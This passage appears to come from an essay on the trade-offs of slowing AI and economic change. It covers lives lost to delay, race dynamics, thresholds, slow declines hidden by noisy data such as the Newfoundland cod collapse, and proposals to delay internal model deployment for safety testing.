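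Slowing down also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would bring forward a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, a delay of 126 days would lead to about 35,000 more deaths.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a forum post, argues that a pause could cost far more than the time it lasts. Investment has driven much of AI's recent progress, and if investors lose confidence, they may not come back for many years. The argument is speculative and applies less to a wait of a few weeks, during which companies keep training and selling models. It is a better reason to slow change steadily than to stop and start.

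A company or country that slows down alone also falls behind its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a game where all would gain from restraint but each does better by defecting. Anthropic's 14-day wait fits this description, since it is much shorter than the wait the company's chief executive recommends for everyone. Countries face the same problem. If two start with equal output and one grows by 10 percent a year while the other grows by 30 percent, the slower one will have less than a fifth of its rival's output after ten years.

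A country might accept a small disadvantage for better information, especially if it can learn from what happens to its rival. But if military strength depends on output, the country may be unable to use what it learns.

### Cliffs and slow declines

An economy that changes slowly can still cross a threshold. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that the driver has to stop to be safe, and that slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour is not enough.

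Slowing does help a government that can see the threshold far enough ahead to stop before it. It also helps if crossing the threshold does limited damage and the government can reverse course. In the earlier example of a changed relationship, welfare falls gradually beyond the threshold, so a government that goes 6 percent too far can turn back with little harm done. If crossing the threshold causes a permanent loss, data that arrive afterward can't prevent it, however slow the change. The government then has to know the mechanism well enough to stop in time, or stay within conditions it already understands.

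A slow decline can also escape notice. With the same welfare formula and 2 percent growth, output takes about nine years to rise from 10 to 12, while welfare falls from 5 to 4.8. By then welfare is falling by about 0.05 a year. If each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, someone who compares each year only with the last will see nothing unusual. Comparing averages over several years with a fixed starting point would eventually reveal the decline.

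In the 1980s, Canadian scientists estimated the number of cod off Newfoundland partly from the catch rates of commercial trawlers. Those rates stayed high as the stock declined, because the remaining fish gathered in dense shoals and the crews knew where to find them. The decline took years, but Canada lost much of that time to respond because the catch rates were misleading. It closed the fishery in 1992, after the stock had collapsed, and three decades later the stock was still far below its former size.

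### Measuring faster

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company register each version of a new model with an auditor and then use it only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. This period would start at 10 days and could rise to 90, since some problems take longer to appear in more capable models.

Governments could apply the same principle to the economy, and faster data would let them accept faster change. Suppose a government wants output to move by no more than 10 percent before it sees the effect. If the data lag by three years, it must hold growth to about 3 percent a year, but if they lag by three months, it could accept 46 percent a year. Quick surveys are usually smaller and noisier, though, so part of this advantage would disappear.

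Faster surveys also can't reveal harm that has not happened yet. American cigarette consumption per person peaked in 1963, but the death rate from lung cancer among men peaked only around 1990. To limit how many people are exposed to delayed harms, a government can let a few regions or industries adopt a technology first, then compare them with the rest. That works poorly for effects that reach the whole country at once, such as a loss of workers' political influence.
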